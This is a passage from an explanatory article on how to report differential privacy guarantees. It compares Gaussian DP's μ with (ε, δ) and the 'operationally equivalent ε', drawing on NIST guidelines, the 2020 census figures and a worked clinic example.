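If the trade-off curve given by μ fits the mechanism's actual trade-off function poorly, the report should also include that function. Reporting the noise, sampling rate and number of steps lets other people repeat the calculation.

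The unit of data that the guarantee protects can matter more than the value of μ. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a coffee stand that sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. If the guarantee covers a single purchase, an attacker may still be able to tell whether this customer bought a few lattes or hundreds. Even if μ is 0.01 per purchase, the rule for groups gives a μ of 6.1 for all 610. Most of the experts in *We Need a Standard* preferred to protect everything that one user contributes.

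Developers often leave tuning out of the μ they report, although it can change the value a great deal. If a developer trains ten models on the same records with different settings, each with μ = 0.5, and publishes the best one, the choice depends on all ten. The composition rule then gives a total μ of 0.5 × √10, or about 1.58. This assumes the models are compared on public data, since scores computed from private records would add to the total. The total may be too high because the other nine models are not released, but reporting 0.5 would leave them out. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing the settings on public data before training on the private records.

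### Official guidance and current practice

NIST's draft guidelines of December 2023 already included GDP. In them, Near and Darais advised developers to design mechanisms around GDP, Rényi DP or zero-concentrated DP where possible, because (ε, δ)-DP permits rare but complete failures of privacy. For comparing guarantees, however, they recommended converting everything to ε and δ, usually with δ = 0.00001, and publishing the original parameters so that readers can repeat the conversion with another δ. They also gave their numerical advice in terms of ε, describing a value of 1 or less as strong protection in most cases and the effect of larger values as less clear.

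The final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), came out in March 2025. According to *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026), the guidelines acknowledge that a single (ε, δ) pair with a small δ can greatly overstate what an attacker can do, and explain that whole curves are harder to interpret and compare. When NIST announced the final guidelines, co-author Gary Howarth said there was "no simple answer" to how an organisation should balance privacy with usefulness.

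Reporting has changed little. In 2026, Kulynych and Honkela wrote that developers almost always give their final guarantees as ε and δ. Dorseuil and colleagues audit mechanisms in terms of μ, but also describe (ε, δ)-DP as the most widely used definition in practice. Gomez and colleagues list values of μ for image classifiers whose developers had originally reported ε and δ. So far, μ is more common in research on attacks and audits than in the privacy statements that accompany releases.

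A lack of software is no longer much of an obstacle to choosing and reporting μ. Gomez and colleagues provide a Python package, gdpnum, that calculates μ and its regret from a privacy accountant's output. A related package, riskcal, calculates the noise needed to keep attack risk within a chosen limit. According to Kulynych, the informal convention in machine learning is still to accept an ε below 10.

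### The case for keeping ε and δ

Terada and colleagues argue that existing rules and comparisons use ε, so a regulator can't apply experience with ε = 1 directly to μ = 0.5. They add that ranking two mechanisms by μ can give the wrong order. If the clinic switched to Laplace noise with the same standard deviation, μ would rise from 0.5 to 0.76, so the count would look less private, but the highest TPR at an FPR of 1% would fall from 3.4% to 2.0%.

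Some useful mechanisms also have no finite μ. Near and Darais mention software that takes a table's categories from the data. Suppose the clinic publishes a noisy count for every diagnosis in its records, instead of using a fixed list of diagnoses. If only one patient has a certain disease, its name can appear in the table only when that patient's record is present. The software can make the name very unlikely to appear by hiding categories with low noisy counts, and δ covers the remaining chance. But no finite μ is valid, because whenever the name appears, it proves that the patient was in the data.

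Terada and colleagues agree that a single (ε, δ) pair is a poor summary. The Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for its 2020 redistricting data, which alone would allow an almost perfect attack. They propose keeping the ε scale but reporting the ε of the pure-DP guarantee that has the same TPR limit as the actual mechanism at a stated FPR. For the census data, this *operationally equivalent ε* is 4.25 at an FPR of 1%, 2.94 at 5% and 3.18 at 10%. The value of 4.25 means that an attacker with an FPR of 1% can identify at most 70% of members.

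This is Kulynych and Honkela's first mapping in reverse. For the clinic's count, the TPR is at most 3.39% at an FPR of 1%, so the equivalent ε is ln(3.39), or 1.22. At an FPR of 0.1% it is 1.57, and at 10% it is 0.78. These values are easy to compare with existing guidance, and they rank mechanisms correctly at each FPR. But each value applies only at its own FPR, and a reader could mistake ε = 0.78 for a guarantee against every attacker. An organisation could also choose the FPR that gives the lowest ε, just as it can now choose δ.

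When a Gaussian curve describes a release well, the report should give both μ and ε. Readers are more familiar with ε, but they can always calculate it from μ and not the other way round. The clinic could report μ = 0.5 and add that this gives ε = 2.0 at δ = 0.00001. For a yes-or-no survey answer or a table with categories taken from the data, ε and δ should come first.
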